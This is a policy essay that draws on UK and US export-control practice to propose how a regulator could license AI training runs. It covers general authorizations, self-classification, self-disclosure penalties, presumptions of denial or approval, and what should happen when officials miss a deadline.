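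The prospect of an audit can still deter a breach. If a prohibited run is worth *g* to the developer and the penalty is *F*, a developer who cares only about money will comply when *a* × *F* is greater than *g*. With a 20 percent chance of detection, a run worth £10 million would need a penalty above £50 million. In 2025, Britain's tax authority reached four settlements for unlicensed exports, worth about £4.3 million in total. British law also allows up to ten years in prison, which may worry a director more than a fine.

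Penalties do little to prevent honest mistakes, because a developer that has misunderstood the rules sees no reason to change its plans. The results of first inspections suggest that new users often make such mistakes. A general authorization is therefore safest where even a run that breaks the terms through an ordinary mistake would be unlikely to cause severe harm. For example, the standard compute estimate can be too low, so that a run turns out a third larger than the developer expected. To allow for that, a regulator could set the ceiling at three-quarters of the level that worries it. This margin would not help if the regulator has misjudged what is dangerous.

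### A sample authorization for weather models

Weather forecasting is a reasonable class to try because its data and outputs are fairly distinctive. The sample below uses the structure of the British licence. The sample's ceiling of 10²³ FLOP is illustrative, and a regulator would need to study real weather models before choosing a number.

1. A registered developer may train a model to forecast the weather if the total training compute does not exceed 10²³ FLOP. The total includes all training of any earlier model that the developer builds on. The developer must use the regulator's published counting method.
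2. The training data may contain only weather observations, maps of land and sea, and the output of physical weather simulations. They may not contain general text or computer code.
3. The model may produce only weather quantities, such as the temperature or rainfall at a given place and time.
4. A developer may not use this authorization if the regulator has told it to apply for an individual license, or if it knows that someone intends to use the model to plan an attack. If it suspects this, it must make reasonable enquiries and resolve the suspicion first.
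5. Before its first run, the developer must register its legal name, a responsible director, the data centers it will use and the address where it keeps records. It may start when it receives a reference number.
6. Before each run, the developer must notify the regulator of the planned compute, location and start date. It must also give its reference number to the data center's operator, who must record the number with the computing job.
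7. The developer must keep the training code, data, computing logs and finished model for four years from the end of the calendar year in which training ends.
8. Inspectors may choose any run, read its records, test the model and obtain the data center's own logs.
9. The developer may use the finished model immediately. It may not publish the parameters or give them to anyone else until 30 days after it tells the regulator that training has ended.
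10. The regulator will normally answer a paperwork error with a warning and a deadline. It may suspend a developer immediately if it has reason to believe that a run breaks conditions 1 to 4. It may remove a developer that gives false information, refuses an inspection or repeats an error after a warning. A suspended developer must stop its current runs under this authorization and keep the resulting models unpublished, but it may apply for individual licenses.

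Conditions 2 and 3 define the class by the model's inputs and outputs, which makes it less vague than the draft treaty's "medical technology" exception. The wording would exclude some useful projects, such as a model that writes forecasts in ordinary English, and their developers would need individual licenses.

The 30-day wait in condition 9, which has no equivalent in the British licence, gives the regulator a chance to act before anyone outside the company has a copy of the model. The notice before each run is less useful for this, because training may finish quickly. At the speed assumed in the draft treaty, 16 H100s would need about 73 days to reach 10²³ FLOP, but 1,000 would need about 28 hours. The wait would be a nuisance for scientists who share their models openly, and it would achieve little if nobody looked at the notices.

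Inspectors could check some of these conditions much more reliably than others.

| Condition | What an inspector could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ceiling | Compare the developer's calculation with the data center's logs | The developer did part of the training at an undeclared site |
| Earlier training counted | Check which parameters the run started from and ask for that model's records | The earlier model came from someone with poor records |
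| Weather data only | Examine samples of the data and repeat a short part of the training | The developer left some data out of its records |
| Weather outputs only | Load the model and examine its outputs | Someone later adapts the model for another purpose |
| Registration, notices and records | Compare them with the data center's records | The developer never registered |
| No known or suspected harmful use | Read correspondence and interview staff | Staff discussed their suspicions only in private |

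The compute ceiling is probably the easiest condition to audit because the data center has its own record of how many chips worked on a job and for how long. The condition on harmful use is the hardest to audit because it depends on what people knew. It would still give staff a reason to ask questions about an unusual customer, and it would give the regulator grounds to act if a damaging email were found.

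These inspections would need more technical skill than the British ones. British inspectors mainly compare documents with the terms of a licence, and they can't give an opinion on how a company has classified its product. An inspector checking a weather model would have to read training code, recognise unsuitable data and notice when the logs didn't match the stated size of the run. Each visit would probably take longer, and the shortage of experts would limit audits as well as individual review.

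## US encryption exports: companies that classify their own products

American makers of encryption products mostly decide for themselves how strictly the law controls what they sell. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and nearly every phone, browser and banking app uses it. By default, a company needs a license to export controlled encryption to any country except Canada, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports. But most products qualify for License Exception ENC, the US form of a general authorization, whose conditions depend on the product's class. In the least sensitive class, the maker classifies the product itself and can ship it the same day. A pause on AI training that relied on developers' own compute estimates would give developers a similar responsibility.

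### From munitions list to yearly report

Until 1996 the United States controlled commercial encryption software as a munition. President Clinton's executive order of November 15, 1996 led to the software's transfer to the Commerce Department's dual-use list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Simplification* (2008). A rule in the Federal Register (2000) was intended to remove controls on free, publicly available encryption software.

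Makers of many other products still had to submit them for a 30-day technical review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* ended that review in 2010 for less sensitive products, whose makers had to register and report once a year instead. The bureau has since dropped the registration, and most mass-market products have needed no yearly report since March 2021, according to Mondaq's *Export Control Reminder*.

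A training regulator would probably face similar pressure to widen its general authorization over time, even though algorithmic progress would already make it more permissive.

### The current classes

The table simplifies the current rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*.

| Product | What the company must do | When it can export |
|---|---|---|
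| Most ordinary products | Classify the product itself and, unless exempt, report it by February 1 of the next year | At once |
| Chips, software toolkits, non-standard encryption and some forensic tools | Send BIS a classification request with technical details | After 30 days, or at once to certain allied countries |
| Network infrastructure, unpublished source code, customised products and tools for breaking into networks | Send the same request, then report sales twice a year | Usually the same, but many foreign government customers still need an individual license |

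The exception does not cover exports to embargoed countries such as Cuba and Iran. A chart in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *When a license is required* shows which other customers require an individual license for each type of product.

The 30-day wait resembles the deadline in the website version of the draft treaty. If BIS has not objected 30 days after it registers a complete request, the company may export. BIS can pause the 30-day count while it gets more information. It can also demand technical details after the 30 days have passed, and if the company doesn't answer within 14 days, BIS can suspend the product's eligibility. Officials can therefore return to something they missed, which would be useful to a training regulator with too many applications.

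The yearly report is a spreadsheet that lists each newly eligible product once. A company with nothing new sends an email saying that nothing has changed. Since the report covers a calendar year, BIS may first hear of a product 13 months after the company began exporting it. On the same schedule, an AI developer that trained a model in January could release it and train its successor before the regulator heard of either. A yearly report would suit training runs so small that the regulator only needs a general picture of the field and some idea of whom to audit.

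### Why products end up in the wrong class

Some of the definitions are vague. The exception describes network infrastructure partly by its typical operators, who include "medium- or large-sized businesses", but it doesn't define those sizes. Another provision covers encryption that the user can "easily" change. Competent engineers could read these phrases differently, just as developers could disagree about whether an AI model is specialised.

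Products also change after their makers classify them. Certain network equipment enters the stricter class when it can carry 250 megabits of encrypted data per second. If a company sells a device that carries 240 and later fits a faster processor that raises the figure to 260, it needs to submit a new classification request, because the change affects the product's eligibility. Routine patches and upgrades don't require a new request, so the engineers might treat the new processor as routine and never mention it to the export office.

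The company also has an interest in the answer. The stricter class brings a wait, a technical questionnaire and sales reports, and it may cost the company some government customers. Nobody has to lie for this to matter. Managers may simply ask for a second opinion when the first answer is inconvenient and accept it when it isn't. (Companies that deliberately design around a limit are a separate problem.)

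An exporter may rely on the maker's own classification of an ordinary product, so a maker's mistake can spread to other companies' exports. Similarly, a developer that fine-tunes someone else's model would depend on the original developer's compute figure.

In its penalty guidelines (*Administrative and Enforcement Provisions*, 2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives honest misclassification as an example of a single error that causes several violations. An exporter who picks the wrong class may ship without a license and then make two false statements on the shipping declaration. BIS generally charges only one violation per export in such cases. It evidently considers honest misclassification common enough to plan for, but the guidelines do not show how often companies misclassify products or which cause is the most important.

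### Wind River's customers

A company can classify its product correctly and still misuse the exception by selling to the wrong customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accused Wind River Systems, a Californian subsidiary of the chipmaker Intel, of doing this with operating software that contained encryption. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Wind River Systems, Inc* (2014), the company made 51 unlicensed exports, worth $2,979,659.73, to government customers in China, Hong Kong, Russia, Israel, South Africa and South Korea between January 2008 and September 2011. Four more exports, worth $27,759, went to Chinese organizations on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive many US goods.

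Wind River reported the exports in April 2012 and agreed in October 2014 to pay $750,000, about a quarter of the value of the sales, without admitting or denying the charges. The legal maximum for each violation was $250,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever was greater, so the maximum for the 55 alleged violations was at least $13.75 million.

The enforcement chief of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave an Intel subsidiary "significant mitigation" for disclosing its unauthorized encryption exports but fined it because the violations had gone on for several years, according to the bureau's *Intel Subsidiary Agrees to $750,000 Penalty for Unauthorized Encryption Exports* (2014). The Register (2014) reported that companies that disclosed such exports had previously received only a warning. The law firm Goodwin's client note *Software Companies Now on Notice That Encryption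 Exports May Be Treated More* (2014) called the fine a sharp departure from past practice.

An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake, for example by counting its training compute correctly but overlooking a condition about who may use the finished model.

### Reporting one's own breach

A voluntary self-disclosure is a company's report of its own breach of the export regulations. The procedure is in section 764.5 of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, in *Part 764*. A company that discovers a significant violation should send a short notice as soon as possible and a full account within 180 days of the notice. BIS recommends that the company also review its exports for the past five years. Senior managers must authorise the disclosure. It counts in the company's favour only if it arrives before the government has learned of the breach from someone else and opened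 an inquiry.

BIS has a quicker procedure for minor errors, such as lost records. A company can combine a quarter's worth of them in one brief report, and BIS generally responds within 60 days with a warning letter or a decision to take no action.

For significant violations, the penalty guidelines set a starting amount that BIS then adjusts.

| | The company disclosed the breach | BIS learned of it another way |
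|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to half the transaction's value | Up to the full value |
| Egregious case | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

Until September 2024, the guidelines also capped the starting penalty in an ordinary case at $125,000 if the company disclosed the violation and $250,000 if it did not. A company that disclosed an unlawful $100 million sale could face a starting penalty of $125,000. BIS removed the caps because it thought penalties that small would not deter violations.

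A company that didn't disclose a violation used to lose only the penalty reduction for disclosing. In April 2023 BIS announced that it would also increase the penalty for deliberately not disclosing a significant violation, as Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self Disclosure Policy* reported. The 2024 rule put this into the regulations. This increase applies only when a company has found a violation and chosen not to report it, which gives a cynical company some reason not to look for violations. But BIS can still increase the penalty if the company ignored obvious warning signs.

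Halving the penalty would be a weak incentive if every disclosure led to a fine. Suppose the full penalty is *F*, BIS fines a share *w* of the companies that disclose, and each of those pays *F*/2. If BIS would detect an undisclosed breach with probability *d*, a company that cares only about money will disclose when

*d* × *F* > *w* × *F*/2, or *d* > *w*/2

If BIS fined everyone who disclosed, the company would disclose only if it thought the chance of detection was above 50 percent. If BIS fined one in twenty, that threshold would fall to 2.5 percent.

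The real share seems to be low. An adviser quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024) said the vast majority of disclosures end in warning letters and that he knew few large organizations that risked staying silent.

Companies use the procedure, though it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the tougher policy. BIS received 80 percent more disclosures of serious violations in fiscal year 2023 than in 2022, according to The Volkov Law Group's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations*. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified* gives an increase of nearly 30 percent for the twelve months after BIS announced its policy changes. Neither gives the number of disclosures. The United States also tightened its export rules considerably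 in 2022, so companies may have had more violations to disclose, and nobody knows how many they left unreported.

Companies that disclose violations can still face large fines. In 2026 BIS fined the German manufacturer Bosch about $36 million over 109 alleged violations (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*). Bosch had sold about $72 million of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates between 2020 and 2024, after misunderstanding a rule that covers some goods made entirely outside the United States. Its US export compliance team had only two people, and staff overlooked warnings from other companies.

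Bosch disclosed the sales, and the Justice Department found no willful violation and declined to prosecute. The fine was still more than three times the $11.4 million pre-tax profit on the sales. Under the old cap, the starting penalty would have been at most about $13.6 million (109 × $125,000).

The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warned that large fines for companies that disclose their own violations could discourage others from doing so. It gave this warning after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fined Exyte, an engineering company that had also disclosed its violations. However, total penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to the *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*, so companies that stay silent now have more to lose too.

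### A training run that grows past its limit

Suppose a pause let developers classify their own training runs, with a general authorization for runs up to 10²⁴ FLOP and individual licenses required above that. A developer plans to train a model with 20 billion parameters on 6.67 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the developer files that estimate and starts training, but later changes its plans.

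| Event | Added compute (FLOP) | New total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 8 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²³ |
| The team adds a trillion tokens of data | 1.2 × 10²³ | 9.2 × 10²³ |
| A fault makes it repeat 300 billion tokens | 3.6 × 10²² | 9.56 × 10²³ |
| It decides to add reinforcement learning | 6 × 10²² | 1.016 × 10²⁴ |

The developer should stop before the reinforcement learning begins, because that is when its forecast first exceeds the limit. The model it has at that point is still lawful. The developer should report the change of plan and then either apply for a license or keep the reinforcement learning below 4.4 × 10²² FLOP.

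The result also depends on whether the regulator counts the discarded steps, which used computing time but did not improve the final model. If the regulator excluded them, the total would be 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP and the developer would need no license. Counting them would be simpler for inspectors, since a data center's logs include discarded work too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has a rule that would make the developer report in time. Anyone who has made a statement to BIS must correct it immediately on learning that a material fact has changed or may change, and failing to do so is a violation. For a training run, the statement would be the original estimate, so the rule would work only if developers filed estimates before they started, which a yearly report doesn't require. A regulator could also require a notice when the forecast passed 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which the developer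 in this example would have had to send when it added the extra data.

Now suppose that the developer misses the problem and finds, partway through reinforcement learning, that it passed 10²⁴ FLOP last week. It should stop training at once, save the model and notify the regulator that day, but it can send the full explanation later. The increased penalty for deliberate silence matters most here, because once managers have seen the figures, they cannot present continued silence as an honest mistake. The BIS guidelines also give credit for stopping immediately, and when officials would probably have licensed the activity anyway. A regulator could reasonably give both kinds of credit for an overrun of less than 2 percent.

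The fines would need a different basis, since a training run has no sale price. They could be based on the cost of the computing, but that may be too low. At the chip speed assumed in the draft treaty, a 10²⁴ FLOP run takes about 280,000 chip-hours, which would cost $700,000 at an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour. Disclosure would halve the starting penalty, saving the developer at most $350,000. A large AI company would probably care much more about losing the right to classify its own runs, because every later project would then have to wait for an official.

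### What to do with the model

A wealthy developer could report its overrun, pay the reduced fine and keep a more capable model than the law allowed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules address part of this problem by barring anyone who knows of a violation from using, selling, transferring or servicing the item involved. A company that discloses a violation can ask permission to resume these activities, but permission does not cancel its liability. Under a similar rule for AI training, a developer that reported an overrun would have to stop using, copying and training the model until the regulator decided what to do with it.

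The regulator could have the developer seal the model in the meantime. The developer would encrypt the weights (the model's parameters) and give the regulator the key, so that neither could run the model alone. Officials could supervise tests and then license the model if they found no serious danger. Sealing suits cases where the developer made an honest mistake, because the regulator can unseal the model later. But it works only if nobody kept another copy, which an inspector would find very hard to confirm.

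Deletion has the same weakness, and it destroys the model that officials would need to test. Automatic deletion would also discourage disclosure. Suppose a developer's model is worth $50 million to it, and if it is caught hiding a breach, it loses the model and pays a $10 million fine. Reporting the breach costs a certain $50 million, even if the regulator waives the fine. Staying silent has an expected cost of $60 million times the chance of detection, so a developer that cares only about money will report only if that chance is above 83 percent.

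A better remedy for an honest overrun is to return to the last checkpoint below the limit. In the example, the developer could keep the model from just before the reinforcement learning and delete everything after it. The developer would lose at most 6 percent of the run's computing and gain nothing from the breach. The Justice Department similarly made Bosch give up its profits on the Huawei sales. The regulator would need to require regular checkpoints, each with a reliable compute count. It should still be able to order full deletion if the breach was deliberate or the model failed its safety tests, even though that would make some developers less willing to report.

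These remedies work only while the developer still controls the model, so the developer should have to check its final count against the data center's logs before publishing the weights.

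## AI chip sales to China: individual US license review and its presumptions

Most makers of encryption products can decide for themselves that a sale is allowed, but an American company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to China has to apply for an individual license. Published rules set whether officials reviewing the application start with a presumption of denial. In January 2026 the starting point changed for one group of chips, including Nvidia's H200, an older processor for training and running AI models. Records since then give some idea of how much such a change matters.

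### One application, step by step

Suppose Nvidia applies to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company. It files electronically with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to the bureau's *Part 750*, officials consider the product, its intended use, the reliability of every party and any relevant intelligence. Within nine days of registering the application, BIS must ask for missing information, return the application if no license is necessary, decide it, or send it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Those departments may review any application, but they can tell BIS to handle certain types without them.

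Each department then has 30 days to recommend approving the application, with or without conditions, or denying it. If it recommends denial, it must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If it sends no recommendation in time, the rules treat it as having no objection to BIS's decision.

When the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee. The applicant may present its case in person, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)*. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the committee's chair, who listens to the departments but decides alone. A department that objects can appeal to higher bodies, which decide by vote. President Clinton set out this system in the executive order *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), and the current regulation keeps its deadlines.

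| Step | Who decides | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State and Energy | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair alone | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Heads of departments, by majority | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | The President | Appeal due by 90 |

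A department has five days to file each appeal, and the steps add up to exactly 90 days. The President has no deadline.

A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the appealing department must sign any later ones. Few departments will ask a cabinet secretary to sign an appeal about an ordinary sale, so most disputes presumably end with the Commerce-appointed chair's decision. A government that copied this system for training licenses would need to consider which ministry appoints the chair, because one that also promotes the AI industry might well choose someone inclined to approve.

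The review can take much longer than 90 days because the count pauses while the applicant answers questions, or while officials check a buyer abroad or seek assurances from a foreign government. Nvidia said the review and licensing of its China sales took more than half a year, Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

If BIS intends to refuse, it must explain its reasons as far as national security allows and list any changes that would make it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice unless BIS announces by then that it has changed its mind. The applicant can then appeal within the government. Clinton's order creates no right to judicial review, so a company can't rely on it to sue over a missed deadline.

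### What a presumption changes

Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them to make an exception. Under a presumption of approval, which the draft treaty gives to some of its carveouts, they approve it unless they find a reason to refuse. Case-by-case review has no published starting point, so officials weigh each application on its facts. Either presumption can be overcome, so a presumption of denial differs from a ban.

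The deadlines and appeals are the same whichever presumption applies, but the presumption probably affects who wins a dispute. A department that opposes a sale can cite a presumption of denial as its regulatory basis, whereas under a presumption of approval it would need evidence against the particular buyer or use.

The presumption also affects what happens when the departments don't respond, because BIS then makes the decision, starting from the published presumption. If all three failed to respond, BIS would therefore tend to refuse the license under one presumption and approve it under the other, even though the rule on silence is the same.

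A presumption of denial also discourages companies from applying. In its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency expected 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when officials will consider the case on its merits. If an application costs *k* to prepare, the license is worth *v* and the chance of approval is *a*, a company that cares only about money will apply when

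*a* × *v* > *k*

Suppose a training license application costs $200,000 in staff time and legal fees. A company that expects to earn $5 million from the model will apply if it sees more than a 4 percent chance of approval. A university lab whose project is worth $300,000 will need at least a 67 percent chance. A presumption of denial could therefore stop the university from applying while barely affecting the company, even if the company's model is more dangerous. A regulator could reduce this effect by waiving fees for small applicants and giving them informal advice before they file.

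### From presumed denial to case-by-case review

The United States introduced controls on advanced AI chips in 2022, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. For years it reviewed applications to sell the most capable chips to China under a presumption of denial. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it also needed a license for the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Officials began granting H20 licenses that August.

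On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Within weeks, the four departments had begun a joint review of the H200 sales, according to five sources cited in the South China Morning Post's *US launches review of Nvidia's H200 chip sales to China* (2025). The January rule then moved chips below set performance limits from presumed denial to case-by-case review. It took effect the day it was published, without a public comment period.

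The new treatment has conditions. An applicant that neither provides the required certification nor commits to providing it before export again faces a presumption of denial. Several of the conditions have plausible equivalents for AI training.

| Condition for chip exports | Possible equivalent for a training run |
|---|---|
| An independent US laboratory tests a sample from each shipment | An independent laboratory tests the partly trained model |
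| The buyer explains how it will screen remote users | The data center explains who can reach the training system |
| A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission | The developer names everyone who will receive the model |
| The buyer's site has adequate physical security | The training site has adequate physical security |
| Exports to China stay below half of the product's US sales, measured in computing power | Licensed runs together stay below a yearly compute limit |

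The last condition addresses a weakness of individual review, since a hundred sales can each look acceptable and still add up to more than officials intended. Training runs could add up in the same way if each produced a small improvement that the next developer used. A yearly compute limit would prevent some of this, but would also encourage developers to apply early, before the allowance ran out.

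The presumption can also depend on where a chip is going. Exports to a Chinese company's site in Beijing can qualify for case-by-case review, but exports to the same company's sites outside China still face a presumption of denial. Officials already use different presumptions for the same chip, and a training regulator could set different presumptions for different kinds of training run.

### What officials approved and what reached China

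From December 2025 to May 2026, BIS approved sales of more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The totals don't separate chips that BIS refused from chips still under review, so they don't give the approval rate among chips it had ruled on.

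BIS approved 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba requested, but everything that Tencent, Baidu and BYD requested, according to Eastland and Ford. The claim about Tencent is uncertain, because J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated report on the same documents, describes a single Nvidia application to send Tencent 445,000 H200s, nearly three times the 150,000 that BIS approved.

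Deliveries were much slower than approvals.

| Time in 2026 | US licensing | Deliveries to China |
|---|---|---|
| February | Security review still under way | None |
| May | About 10 Chinese companies licensed | None |
| July | Licenses in place | "Minimal" |
| August to October | Licenses in place | Limited deliveries |
| November | New restrictions on remote use abroad | Nvidia has stopped shipping |

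American review was an obstacle in the early months. In February the State Department was pressing for tougher limits, and Chinese companies were holding back orders until they knew whether they would get licenses and on what terms, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Standard's *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Later that month, a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

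By May, a shortage of licenses no longer explained the lack of deliveries. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributes the delay to Beijing's security concerns as well as American export rules. On July 14, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that his statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

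Deliveries increased after China changed its import policy. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that by August China was admitting limited numbers of H200s under case-by-case licenses, but required each company to keep most of the chips the US allowed it to buy outside the mainland. Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion of licensed chip sales to China in the quarter ending in October, about 2.2 percent of its data center revenue, up from less than 1 percent in the previous quarter.

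Deliveries cannot exceed the number of chips that the United States licenses, that China admits or that buyers order. For most of 2026, China's limit was apparently the lowest of the three. American officials had licensed hundreds of thousands of chips before deliveries began, so an even more permissive presumption would probably have made little difference that summer. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping. Nvidia has not explained why it stopped.

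The later figures are hard to reconcile. Financial Express reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, awaiting entry to the mainland. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 per chip, far below the price of an H200. Nvidia may not have counted most of those chips as sales in that quarter, or the estimate may be wrong.

The presumption's effect on American decisions is also hard to isolate. The President had promised the sales five weeks before the rule changed, so officials already knew what he wanted. They might have approved many of the same sales under a presumption of denial, which permits exceptions.

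A company might get a training license and postpone the run for two years, by which time better algorithms could make the model much more capable than the reviewer expected. Training licenses should therefore expire fairly soon, perhaps after six months, and developers should have to report when they start a run. Otherwise, a regulator could approve many runs that look acceptable individually but later all begin at once.

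### How good was the review?

The listed address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, was an empty building, according to a New York Times investigation relayed in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Corporate records linked its owners to a private equity firm under US restrictions, and two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front. A visit to the address might have alerted reviewers. New Matrix is one buyer among many, and reporters look for the worst cases, so this example doesn't show how often reviewers were wrong.

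Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review, because more than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). His percentage is right, but his criticism is weakened by the fact that only one of the four companies, Tencent, was clearly on the list before the approvals. The Pentagon briefly added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February, withdrew that version of the list, and added them again in June. Tencent had been listed since January 2025 and was still approved for more chips than the other three combined.

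The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pushed staff to approve sales faster. According to a committee summary in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, Commerce showed Nvidia its proposed license conditions, and Nvidia relayed edits suggested by Alibaba and ByteDance. It is unclear whether officials adopted any of them.

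Consulting applicants can be sensible because they know which conditions are workable. A training regulator would probably need to ask developers how often they could stop a run for tests. But if only the largest developers see the draft conditions, the final ones may be easy for them to meet and hard for everyone else. Publishing the draft would give smaller developers and outside critics the same chance to comment.

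### Which presumption suits a training license

The case for presuming denial is strongest where a mistake is irreversible. Suppose an official thinks a run has a probability *p* of producing a dangerous model. If it doesn't, society gains *B*, and if it does, society suffers harm *H*. Approval is better than refusal when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*, or *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

An official should approve any training run with less than about a 9 percent chance of danger if the harm would be ten times the benefit, but the chance must be below about 0.01 percent if the harm would be 10,000 times the benefit. An official can reasonably conclude that a small weather model meets even the stricter test, but nobody has a method for showing that a new frontier model does. Refusal is therefore the sensible starting point for a frontier model, and the developer has to find better evidence.

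The developer is also best placed to find the evidence. It has the training data, code and test results from its earlier models, while the regulator sees only what the developer submits. The developer therefore gains by submitting as little as possible if the regulator bears the burden of proof, but an incomplete application hurts its chances if it must make the case itself.

A presumption of denial could amount to a ban with extra paperwork if no developer can produce the necessary evidence. Officials would spend months on applications they were always going to refuse. An open ban would then be more honest and would free scarce experts for other work. But testing methods may improve, and a presumption allows officials to approve a well-supported application without waiting for new legislation.

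That flexibility could also weaken the pause. A government can change a presumption quickly, as the January rule showed, and companies with a lot of money at stake will lobby for the change. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied hard before the President allowed H200 sales. If lawmakers wanted strict treatment of frontier runs to last, they could put the presumption in a statute that only they could amend.

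A presumption of approval would protect useful work from overcautious or slow officials. It would also limit arbitrary refusals, such as the commercially motivated ones that the draft treaty could allow. A developer could challenge such a refusal more easily if inspectors had to approve unless they could identify a specific danger.

The main weakness of a presumption of approval is that an official who doesn't understand an application has no grounds for refusing it. The less officials knew about frontier training, the more runs they would approve. This is tolerable when the worst likely result is a poor chemistry model, but not when the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

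Applicants can be protected against arbitrary refusal even under a presumption of denial. US export officials who presume denial must still give reasons, allow a response and list changes that might lead to approval. A training regulator could give developers the same rights while presuming denial for large runs. Export applicants have little recourse outside the government that refused them, so the regulator could also let developers appeal to a panel outside the licensing body.

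### What silence should mean

Export rules give silence several different meanings, depending on whose it is.

| Who is silent | Result |
|---|---|
| A department consulted on an export license, for 30 days | It has no objection to BIS's decision |
| A department that loses a dispute, for 5 days | The decision becomes final |
| BIS, for 45 days after a notice of intended refusal | The refusal becomes final |
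| BIS, for 30 days after a complete encryption classification request | The company may generally export |

Officials must decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but the rule doesn't grant a license automatically if they miss that deadline. The website version of the draft treaty, by contrast, treats 30 days of silence as approval.

If applications are approved automatically when officials don't respond in time, protection falls as more applications go unread. Suppose officials examine 60 percent of applications in time and recognise half of the dangerous runs among them. If the unread applications are approved automatically, 70 percent of dangerous runs go ahead. If they stay blocked, only 30 percent do, but 40 percent of harmless runs are blocked too. Blocking unread applications is clearly better for runs that could cause a catastrophe, while automatic approval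 may be acceptable for small scientific models.

If the regulator missed its deadline on an application for a large training run, the application could go to a named senior official, who would have to sign an approval or refusal within a week. Someone would then be answerable for the delay, and no application would be approved just because the deadline had passed. The regulator could also publish the number of overdue cases each month. Officials might still refuse difficult applications just to clear them, so developers would need the right to reapply.

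A different rule should apply when a consulted agency does not respond. Treating silence as no objection prevents one agency from blocking a training run by ignoring the request. This is sensible if another body can judge the danger, but reckless if only the silent agency has the staff to do so. For instance, if a national laboratory were the only body able to assess biological risks, a run using virus data should require its signature.

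### Different presumptions for different runs

A regulator could vary the presumption according to the likely harm and how easily officials could reverse a mistake.

| Type of run | Presumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific model slightly above the limit for a general authorization | Approval | Delay is probably the larger cost |
| Fine-tuning a capable model for a narrow task | None (case-by-case) | The starting model matters more than the compute |
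| Safety research on a deliberately deceptive model | None (case-by-case) | The research is useful, but the result needs secure storage |
| New general-purpose model near the frontier | Denial | Officials can't reliably predict what it will be able to do |

Developers would want their runs to fall under a more lenient presumption, so a company might describe a general model as scientific because half its data came from journals. The rules would need to cover runs that fit two descriptions, and the safest answer is to apply the stricter presumption. The regulator could also check the description before applying any presumption, much as BIS checks the classification on an export application in the first nine days.

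The January rule suggests a way to avoid a strict division between these types. A frontier developer could move from presumed denial to case-by-case review by meeting published conditions, such as using a secure data center, keeping the model private and paying an independent laboratory to test it. This would reward developers for taking precautions, which a fixed presumption doesn't. However, meeting the conditions would show only that the developer could contain a dangerous model, not that it would avoid making one.

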